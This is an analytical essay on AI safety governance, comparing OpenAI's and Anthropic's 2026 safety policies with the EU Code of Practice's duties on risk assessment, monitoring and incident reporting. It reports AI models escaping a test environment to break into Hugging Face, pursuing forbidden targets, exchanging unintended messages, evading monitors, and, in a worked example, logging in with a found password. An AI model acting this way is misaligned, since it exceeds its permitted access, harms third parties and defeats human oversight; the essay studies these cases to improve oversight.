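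*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety process for training runs. The team responsible for a run explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and notice if something goes wrong. A colleague from outside the team then writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders from research and safety, including the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

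The individual veto could make a substantial difference. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous run, at least one would object about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^3), but a majority would object only about 22 percent of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because executives of the same company who read the same documents under the same deadlines are far from independent. The dissenting report should help, because it gives each executive a reason to object.

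The guidelines also provide for pausing runs that have already started. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run at once if anyone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. That condition is very similar to Part 5's fourth trigger, the discovery of a new hazard or a failing control, which Anthropic's reporting rules lack. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause, notify any outsiders affected and publish its findings.

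A rule like this might have helped after the compromise OpenAI found on 5 July. But OpenAI was running a test at the time, and the requirement for a safety case applies to training runs. A developer could follow the guidelines closely and still give less scrutiny to the kind of work that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, which makes that gap less likely. During research, the safeguards are mainly meant to contain the model. When employees start using it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and watches it closely. After release, the safeguards must also deal with misuse by the public and with misbehaviour on a much larger scale. The plan covers incident response and disclosure separately.

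OpenAI called the September guidelines initial and was still putting them into practice when it published them. If fully carried out, the guidelines would add duties throughout a model's life that the 2025 framework mostly reserved for models at the Critical level.

### A proposal for shared thresholds

While adding these duties, OpenAI also called for new thresholds. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September, asked for common measurements and shared incident-reporting procedures. The next month, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for pacing AI development through government action and agreements among developers.

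OpenAI published the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

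Constantin reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

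Perplexity has one advantage over existing thresholds: it measures general ability, so a developer wouldn't have to predict which skill might be dangerous. But it is only indirectly related to harm. Nobody can determine from a score of 5 whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and the score stays the same if engineers give the model better tools or more time to reason. Developers would also have to agree on a test text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

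OpenAI adds that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a better basis for a stop because it considers both how capable the model is and whether a safeguard works. This limit could apply very soon, since Astra could already evade OpenAI's monitors in some tests when told to.

The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is about right as a description of the position at the end of November, because nobody had set a limit. But it is too dismissive of the principle, since a limit that moves only when a developer proves its safeguards work would restrict what companies can do.

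Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a complete halt as unworkable and undesirable but wants legislation to slow development. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments, audits, speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to such evaluators and begun working with them. By the end of November, the heads of both companies were publicly asking for coordination among developers, which Karnofsky had argued in February wasn't a plausible basis for a safety policy.

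### Does a continuous cycle rule out a fixed stop?

Anthropic and OpenAI both moved toward continuous management in 2026, but they differed in how they treated stopping development. Anthropic adopted a regular review and removed the main consequence of a bad result. OpenAI added checks during training, gave several people the power to halt a training run, and proposed further thresholds. However, its older promise to halt development had proved in August to be weaker than it sounded.

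Karnofsky thinks the new roadmap couldn't have coexisted with the old policy, because teams need to know whether to pursue achievable goals or do whatever would make the risk very low. He sees less conflict between Risk Reports and fixed stops, but expects the people writing the reports would be under constant pressure to conclude that no stop was due.

That pressure depends on the kind of stop. Anthropic's old promise could have meant a pause of several years, beginning when its own staff made a difficult judgement and ending when they met a standard that the company had never defined. An airline's wind limit delays a flight by an hour, depends on a reading that anyone can check, and ends when the wind drops. OpenAI's automatic pause after an unanswered alert is similar. In both cases, *C* in the earlier formula is small, so staff have little reason to avoid triggering the stop. Stops like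 these fit easily into a continuous cycle, and the years of unanswered warnings at Reagan National suggest that they improve it.

Small stops can't deal with every danger. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, pausing one training run for an afternoon would achieve nothing, and a monitor can't raise an alert about behaviour it doesn't detect. Dangers like these may require a long and expensive stop, and Karnofsky has good reasons to doubt that a company will stop itself whenever its own rules require it. His argument implies that the decision should belong to somebody with less to lose, such as a regulator, and that the same rule should apply to competitors.

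The voluntary pauses of 2026 only partly answer this doubt. OpenAI stopped some of its training after break-ins and escapes. Anthropic's November pause was more precautionary, but the company had just declared its top threshold met and could choose the terms of the pause. Neither case shows what a developer would do if the evidence were ambiguous, nothing had yet gone wrong and a rival was about to release a better model.

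Anthropic could commit to stopping under set conditions without returning to the old promise. For example, it could agree to hold back its next major release while a Risk Report is overdue or, if a report finds that a threshold has been crossed, until an outside reviewer has commented on it. Either delay would probably last weeks rather than years, and outsiders could see whether the company had complied.

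## What does the EU Code require during a model's life?

EU law requires some of the same work as the pauses and Risk Reports of 2026, which were voluntary commitments that companies could revise. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A risk is systemic if it comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

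Article 55 doesn't specify how often to assess a model or what should prompt a new assessment. Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the European Commission.

### The Code's legal status

A company that doesn't follow the Code may show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance and promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

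The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, less than a week before enforcement began. It did not change Article 55 or the articles on the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and on fines for their providers. It slightly changed the status of codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through a binding legal measure, but now it only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the amendment's preamble, codes have "limited legal effect", and following one creates no presumption that a company obeys the law. This probably changes little for developers, since the Commission had already found the Code adequate.

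The amendment matters more for products because it expanded the supervisory role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office can now inspect the premises of a company that builds a product, such as a chatbot, on its own model.

### Who has signed, and who enforces

The Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so the list alone doesn't show which of the 21 signed it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly have such models, so the chapter applies to them. Meta declined to sign, and China's Zhipu.ai, which had joined the Seoul commitments, isn't on the list either. Article 55 still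 applies to both companies if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. For models that were already on the market, enforcement was to begin in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

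The Commission's ability to check the companies' evidence is less certain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But the AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

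### Two layers of assessment

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's equivalent of a frontier safety policy. The company sets out how it judges whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each risk level, and who is responsible. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of giving it final approval.

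Measure 1.2 of the Code requires two layers of assessment. In the first, which continues throughout the model's life, the developer runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Framework. It can define these by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, computing power per answer, or the tools the model can use. After release, it also monitors the model and takes account of serious incidents. If any of this suggests a problem, the developer must test more broadly or deeply, or move to the second layer.

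The second layer is a full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that could come from the model.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

In the first step, the developer always considers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, the developer describes scenarios in which the harm might happen.

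To analyse a risk, the developer combines tests of the model with outside information, such as incident databases and expert interviews, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word like "moderate". The tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as a likely attacker could and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests giving test teams at least 20 business days for most risks. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the developer has searched for them and found none.

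The developer must complete a full assessment before releasing the model, and again whenever it has to update its Model Report. An assessment doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid. For example, if engineers give a model a new tool for writing software, last month's biology results may still apply.

### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 covers the period from a model's release until the developer withdraws it from sale. The developer must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The Code lists eleven methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The developer must consider these methods but doesn't have to use every one. A developer that runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with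 ChatGPT, must also monitor the model there.

The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if any. The developer chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, but it can't retaliate against those who follow the rules. It also normally can't withhold their findings for more than 30 business days, which limits its power to suppress embarrassing results.

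### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Measure 4.1 requires developers to set systemic risk tiers, which are similar to capability thresholds, for each of the four listed risks. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one must be above the model's present level, so that there is always a further tier to serve as a warning as models improve. For other risks, developers may use a different kind of test if tiers are unsuitable.

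The developer decides where to set the tiers and which risks are acceptable, but must justify both to the AI Office. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understated its ability, or somebody gets around the safeguards. The Code gives no formula for this margin, but by the earlier calculation, a developer that checked every six months and needed three months to install safeguards would have to act when its models were at about a sixth of the dangerous level. The margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose last forecast was too low has a reason to widen it.

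Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must take the necessary steps, which may mean delaying the release, restricting who can use the model, or withdrawing it. It then adds safeguards and reassesses the risks before going ahead.

This rule is stricter than Anthropic's current policy. A signatory would break the Code if it reported an unacceptably high risk and released the model anyway, as Williams and Freund feared Anthropic might. But a company that sets its own standard of acceptable risk can avoid reporting that a model has failed it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is a reason to expect some companies to try.

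### Keeping the Model Report current

The developer records all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office should normally have by the day of release. The developer has to explain in the report why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that argument would no longer hold, which means naming some of its own future triggers.

Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument. The Code gives five examples:

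- One of the conditions named in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities, behaviour or tools have changed materially, or will do so.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New research suggests that the earlier tests were misleading.

This list is wider than the reporting triggers in Anthropic's policy because it can include near misses at other companies. The update is due within a "reasonable amount of time". A developer that deliberately changes a model it sells must finish the full assessment and the update before the change reaches customers.

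There is also a fixed deadline. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update in three cases:

- The model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

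The first exception is limited, because a serious new jailbreak could itself be grounds for an update even if the model hasn't changed. The third exception has a weaker basis, because it can rely on comparison with a model that nobody has assessed under the Code. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different danger. The reference model needs a full assessment of its own unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and there is no other reason to think it unsafe.

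### Reporting serious incidents

Serious incidents have reporting deadlines separate from those for the Model Report. They are counted from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
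| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. A near miss on its own has no reporting deadline.

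These deadlines don't help if a company is slow to notice an incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog post, according to 高. Under a five-day rule, OpenAI's first report wouldn't have been due until 25 July, five days after it linked its models to the break-in and about two months after the first warning signs.

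### The yearly Framework assessment

Measure 1.3 applies to the developer's process rather than to one model. A signatory must assess its Framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed. Reasons could include a major change in how it builds models, safeguards that are becoming less effective, and incidents or near misses which suggest that a model's risks aren't acceptable.

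The assessment has two parts. In the first, the company considers whether its methods suit its models, now and over the next 12 months. In the second, it lists every time it failed to follow the Framework since the last assessment, explains why, and plans how to prevent further breaches. Airlines similarly check whether staff comply with a control separately from whether the control works. The company does the assessment itself, but the Code also expects some internal audit and, where appropriate, outside assurance.

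### One model from training to its first anniversary

Suppose a developer starts training its first model with systemic risk on 4 January 2027 and notifies the Commission the same day. The dates and results in this example are invented, but the deadlines come from the Code.

| Date | What the developer does | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18 January, 1 February and 1 March 2027 | Runs lighter evaluations at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 training operations | Change: more training |
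| By 1 February | Approves its Framework | Calendar: four weeks after notification |
| From 1 February | Tests cyber ability more deeply and starts building safeguards | Capability tier: the score passes a warning line |
| March and April | Completes the full assessment | Change: the coming release |
| April | Adds safeguards against cyber misuse and reassesses the risk | Capability tier: the model has reached the first one |
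| 3 May | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | Change: the release |
| Before 2 August | Reassesses the model and updates the report | Change: new tool access |
| 20 September to 18 October | Investigates a near miss and updates the report | Event |
| By 18 April 2028 | Updates the report again | Calendar: six months since the last update |
| By 3 May 2028 | Assesses its Framework | Calendar: 12 months since release |

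The developer trains at a steady rate of 10^25 operations a week. Each trigger point is double the one before, so the gaps between evaluations grow from one week to two and then four. If training continued to 16 × 10^25, the next gap would be eight weeks. The Code would allow the developer to add a time limit, such as an evaluation at least every three weeks, but doesn't require one.

A model reaches the developer's first cyber tier if it can break into 20 of 40 weakly defended practice networks, and the second if it can break into well-defended networks. To leave a margin, the developer acts once a model breaks into 10 of the 40. The model breaks into 4 on 18 January and 11 on 1 February.

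In the full assessment, testers give the model better tools and it breaks into 23 of the 40, so it has reached the first tier. It fails on all ten well-defended networks, but after so few trials its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The developer tests it on 50 more, and it fails on all of them. This lowers the upper bound to about 5 percent, and the developer concludes that the model is below the second tier. Without safeguards, though, anybody could use the model to attack weakly defended networks, so the developer adds classifiers and customer identity checks. After a second round of assessment, it finds the risk acceptable.

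The AI Office receives the Model Report on the day of release. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The Code doesn't require the office to approve anything before release, whereas an aircraft maker needs a certificate for its design.

One condition in the report is that the model can't act inside customers' own computer systems. The developer wants to launch a tool on 2 August that lets the model do this. If the developer allows 20 business days for new cyber tests, it has to start them by 5 July. It approves the updated report on Friday 30 July and must send it to the AI Office within five business days, by 6 August. The AI Office may therefore first read about the tool four days after customers start using it.

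On 20 September, the model is repairing a customer's software when it finds a supplier's password and tries to log in to the supplier's network. The supplier's security system blocks the attempt, and the customer tells the developer that day. The developer suspends the new tool, finds the cause, and approves an updated report on 18 October. The developer has to get the report to the AI Office by 25 October, 35 days after the event.

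If the login had worked and the model had copied customer records, the developer would probably have had a serious breach to report by 25 September. Its own safeguards failed just as badly in the near miss, where only the supplier's defences prevented a breach. The developer may also have to carry out an early Framework assessment if the near miss suggests that the model's risks weren't acceptable after all.

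Without these updates, the first six-monthly report would have been due on 3 November. The Code requires an updated report "at least every six months", which most naturally means six months from the latest update. The October update therefore moves the next deadline to 18 April 2028. If the developer planned to release a more capable model on 10 May, it could skip the April update.

It would still have to assess its Framework by 3 May. The adherence part should cover any evaluation it ran late or skipped. In the adequacy part, it would have to ask whether its process can handle the next year's models, and why its July assessment didn't anticipate a model using a password it happened to find.

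## Do the Code's duties amount to a continuous cycle?

The Code's duties mostly amount to a continuous cycle once a model is on sale. A signatory must keep monitoring the model, and if there are signs of a problem it may have to return to the first step of a full assessment, much as an airline returns to system analysis when a control fails. The cycle is weaker before release, and the developer nearly always assesses a model rather than the company itself.

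The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) concludes that the Code emphasises continuous risk management throughout a model's life, but also says that developers must carry out the full process "whenever major deployment decisions are made". Both descriptions are accurate, because the lighter duties apply all the time while the most demanding work is triggered mainly by a release or a significant change.

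### Repetition over time

Repetition is the part of a continuous cycle that the Code covers best. New evidence can at any time reopen the question of whether a model's risks are acceptable, and for the most capable models the six-month deadline usually requires another review even without it.

The Code's duties can leave a gap between the end of training and release. The developer has no customers to monitor yet and no Model Report to update. It must still run lighter evaluations at its trigger points, but if it has defined all of them by training compute, as in the earlier example, it will reach no more of them once training stops. Suppose training ends in January, the full assessment starts in May, and staff use the model to write code until June. The developer can then go four months without a scheduled test, during which engineers may give the model new tools and access to more of the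 company's systems.

Trigger points based on tools or the number of people with access would close this gap. The Code suggests both but doesn't require them, although the AI Office could object if a developer used neither.

The full process starts when a developer releases a model or updates its Model Report. Neither happens for an unreleased model that the developer never plans to sell, so the process doesn't start. Some of the most capable models may go without it for a long time.

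California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on internal use. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are therefore regular even when no release is near. But the law is much less specific than the Code about what an assessment must contain, so a developer could report every quarter on fairly shallow work. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law to keep its legal duties apart from the voluntary promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

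### Hazards nobody has listed

The Code requires a much wider search for sources of systemic risk than most frontier safety policies do. Samwald and colleagues list 37 possible sources in the Code's appendices, and only 14 of them are capabilities. Ten are propensities, such as a tendency to ignore the law or collude with other models. The other 13 mostly concern a model's surroundings, including what tools it can use, how closely people supervise it and whether the developer's infrastructure is secure. The list is explicitly open-ended.

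After this wide search, the developer may drop any risk that isn't systemic, unless it is one of the four that the Code always requires developers to include.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a borderline case of systemic risk. The Code lists public mental health among its examples of what to consider, and ChatGPT certainly has the necessary reach. However, a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, and OpenAI could have argued that this one wasn't, because a much weaker model can flatter people too. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is easier to exclude, because one web form affects very few people, none of them in the EU.

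Part 5 has no similar test of scale. An airline has to deal with even a single airport's badly placed wind sensor if it could foreseeably contribute to an accident. This matters because small events are often the first evidence of a larger problem. The Code covers some of them as near misses, but only if they could have become serious incidents. A developer that judges an odd event to be harmless has little reason under the Code to consider whether the event shows a weakness in its controls.

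Even so, the Code requires more than rerunning the same tests. The developer must also do open-ended testing, which gives staff time to look for behaviour that nobody predicted, and must consider incidents involving other companies' models.

### A model or a company?

The Code does cover how a developer is organised. A developer can meet the Code's rule on responsibilities by having a board committee oversee risk management and making the heads of research and products responsible for the risks their work creates. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, must then monitor how those risks are managed and cannot also run research or products. An audit function checks whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

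The Code's division of responsibility separates the person checking the risk from the people who have to meet a release date. Part 5 instead makes one accountable executive ultimately responsible. The Code's division should make bad decisions easier to challenge, but it could also make it less clear who is responsible for them.

Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's signs of such a culture include reporting channels that staff use, surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who go to the authorities. These are only examples, whereas Part 5 requires a confidential reporting system in any organisation large enough to need one.

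The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. It concentrates on who should be responsible for what, because that most needs clarifying. It was published in October, 15 months after the Code came out, so companies had been allocating responsibilities for some time without this guidance.

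The Code's focus on models is clearest in what triggers a risk assessment. Suppose a developer replaces half of its evaluation team with new recruits, as Boeing replaced experienced workers in 2022. The Code's indicative qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, offer some protection, but the change in staff doesn't itself trigger a risk assessment. Even a material change in how the company develops models is listed as an example of grounds for an early Framework assessment only if the company can foresee that the change will make some model's risks unacceptable. Part 5 would require the company to assess the change to find out whether it will do so.

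Information also flows mostly towards the developer and the AI Office. Developers must make it easy for customers and other outsiders to report serious incidents to them. The Code has no clear counterpart to Part 5's duty to warn another organisation that could deal with a hazard. If a developer found a weakness in a contractor's test range, it would probably tell the contractor, but the Code wouldn't require it to warn the contractor's other clients.

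### What still depends on thresholds

Capability thresholds remain central to the decision to go ahead, because the tiers for the four compulsory risks must include capability. Developers may also include measures of a model's propensities or of the risk itself.

The Code discourages a developer from loosening its tiers to suit a release, but doesn't prevent it. CSET overstates the advantage of defining tiers in advance when it argues that a developer which does so can't adjust its tolerance for a release. A developer must approve its first Framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but it can update the Framework later. If it approved a looser tier the day before a release, it would have five business days to send the new version to the AI Office, so customers could already be using the model when the Office received it. The developer would have to explain the change in a changelog,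 so it couldn't loosen the tier secretly, and doing so would be embarrassing and possibly expensive.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes pairing capability with a second trigger. The study appeared in a collection for the EU's Joint Research Centre, but it is an outside expert's opinion and draws on the third draft of the Code. It also concerns an earlier decision about which models the EU should classify as having systemic risk.

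Under the proposal, every general-purpose model would undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a set capability level, or intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model actually produces dangerous answers or behaves harmfully. Vanschoren reports that many models failed one such benchmark, AI Luminate, more than 10 percent of the time. Experts would update the tests about every six months, because models soon become too capable for them.

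The second trigger is meant to catch models that are dangerous without being among the most capable. But the cost-saving design partly defeats this purpose, since most models below the capability level would never take the full safety tests. A weak model with unusually good knowledge of chemical weapons might pass the first round unnoticed. Existing safety benchmarks also cover only some of the relevant dangers.

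Developers could still add a propensity trigger to their own tiers. After the July break-in, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often went after forbidden targets when its usual safeguards were off. A propensity trigger might have required OpenAI to act on that result even if the model's cyber rating stayed at High. But OpenAI built the test only after the break-in, and a propensity trigger can't help until someone has devised the right test.

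### How much room does "appropriate" leave?

The Code requires trigger points, risk scenarios, monitoring and safety margins to be "appropriate", a word that is vague on its own. But a company can't defend a weak method just by calling it appropriate, because the glossary limits the word to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The preamble adds that this will often require methods that are at least state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means.

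The difficulty is that the standard depends partly on the developers themselves. The Code defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as work that goes beyond it. Only a few companies build such models. If one publishes a better way to contain models during tests, the others may have to catch up. But if they all rely on the same weak method, the AI Office has to look to outside research for a higher standard.

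In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the strongest case against relying on the Code's assurances. She argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and that companies make important choices, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

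The criticism is slightly unfair to the Code, because signatories must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions, which the office can request. But this doesn't answer the point about comparison, since two companies could stop testing for different reasons and both describe their methods as state of the art. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET also criticises this limit.

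Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. OpenAI did this around the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began. Such an account can help outsiders compare a policy with the Code, but it is the company's description of itself, and the July incident had just shown that what happens in a test can differ greatly from a published policy.

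The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models rarely covers a leading developer's new flagship, which normally scores higher than every earlier model and so has no suitable reference model. A company further behind can use another developer's model as its reference, but only if it has enough information about that model, including its design and safeguards. The exception therefore mainly helps with smaller models and with companies catching up to openly available ones.

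The Code lets a developer skip some work by relying on a reference model, but if the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another one or do the skipped work. That is a long time to keep selling a model whose main evidence of safety no longer holds, although the developer would also have to update its Model Report if the finding undermined the case for the model.

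The other weakness is gradual drift. The Code is unclear on whether a model that benefited from the exception can become the reference for the next one. If it can, and a developer treated a 2 percent rise in score as negligible, ten successive models could raise the score by about 22 percent (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22) without any single step looking important. The developer isn't supposed to ignore a material rise in risk, but it would be comparing each model with the last one and might not notice the total increase.

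### The July incident under the Code

OpenAI had signed the Code before its models broke into Hugging Face. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available by the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as versions of the same model, so GPT-5.6 Sol was still covered when OpenAI switched off its refusals. It is harder to say whether the Code covers the other model, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission had no power to enforce the Act in July, so the table shows what a company that carefully followed the Code would have had to do.

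| Stage | Relevant duty | Would it lead someone to examine the test environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the test | Draw out the model's full abilities, using a version with few safeguards where appropriate | No, and it makes containment more important |
| Preparing the test | Show that the results are valid outside the test | Probably, but to judge the results rather than the containment |
| Preparing the test | Keep models in sandboxes | Yes, but mainly to stop them from taking their own weights |
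| 27 June and 5 July | Respond to security alerts in a timely and effective way | Yes |
| After 5 July | Reassess the risk if a near miss has undermined the case for the model | Yes, but without a fixed deadline or an automatic pause |
| After 20 July | Find the root cause, including any safeguards that failed | Yes |

The Code's rules on testing could have made this incident more likely. They push developers to give models enough time, tools and freedom to show what they can do. This helps measurement but is dangerous if the test machines are connected to the internet. Developers must protect evaluations appropriately when they give testers deeper access to a model, but that rule refers to risks to the model's security. The compulsory security measures also aim to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. An engineer could therefore check that the weights were safe without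 considering what the model might do to other people's computers.

A developer is more likely to reach that question through loss of control, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Anyone thinking seriously about loss-of-control scenarios for a model with strong cyber abilities should have considered an escape from a test. But the Code doesn't name that scenario, and it leaves the number and detail of scenarios to the developer's judgement. Under Part 5, a new or revised test environment would itself have triggered the review.

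The Code could have helped more once there were warnings. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages in unintended ways. Because the Code lists collusion between models as a source of risk, a team using that list would have had reason to treat the messages as evidence about safety, not just as a curiosity. According to the Code's preamble, information about an incident is also often scattered or lost by the time a developer recognises it, which fairly describes OpenAI's difficulty connecting the May and June observations.

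The best opportunity came on 5 July, when OpenAI found a serious compromise of an internal service. If it had classed this as a serious cybersecurity breach and known that day that its models were responsible, its first report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. To write the report, someone would have had to set out the chain of events and OpenAI's response, which might well have brought the earlier warnings together in time.

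OpenAI could instead have classed the compromise as a near miss. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, this might have required a new assessment and an updated Model Report, but only within a "reasonable" time. A careful assessment could easily take weeks, and OpenAI restarted its tests after two days. The Code forbids a developer to continue using a model once the developer finds the risks unacceptable, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to stop while assessing them. This seems to be the most important omission for an incident like this one.

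The duties are much stronger after the break-in. A root cause analysis has to cover failed safeguards, so someone would have had to examine the test environment. Other signatories with similar models would also have had to consider whether the incident undermined their own assessments. Anthropic did roughly this when it searched its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Requiring every signatory to consider the question is better than waiting for one careful company to volunteer.

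### Was the incident reportable?

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to an earlier report linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, however, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report.

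Part of the trouble is that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cyberattacks separately, though it covers the other kinds of harm for which the Code sets reporting deadlines. If the two conflict, the Act's definition prevails. An attack that does little lasting damage may therefore be urgent under the Code but not clearly a serious incident under the Act.

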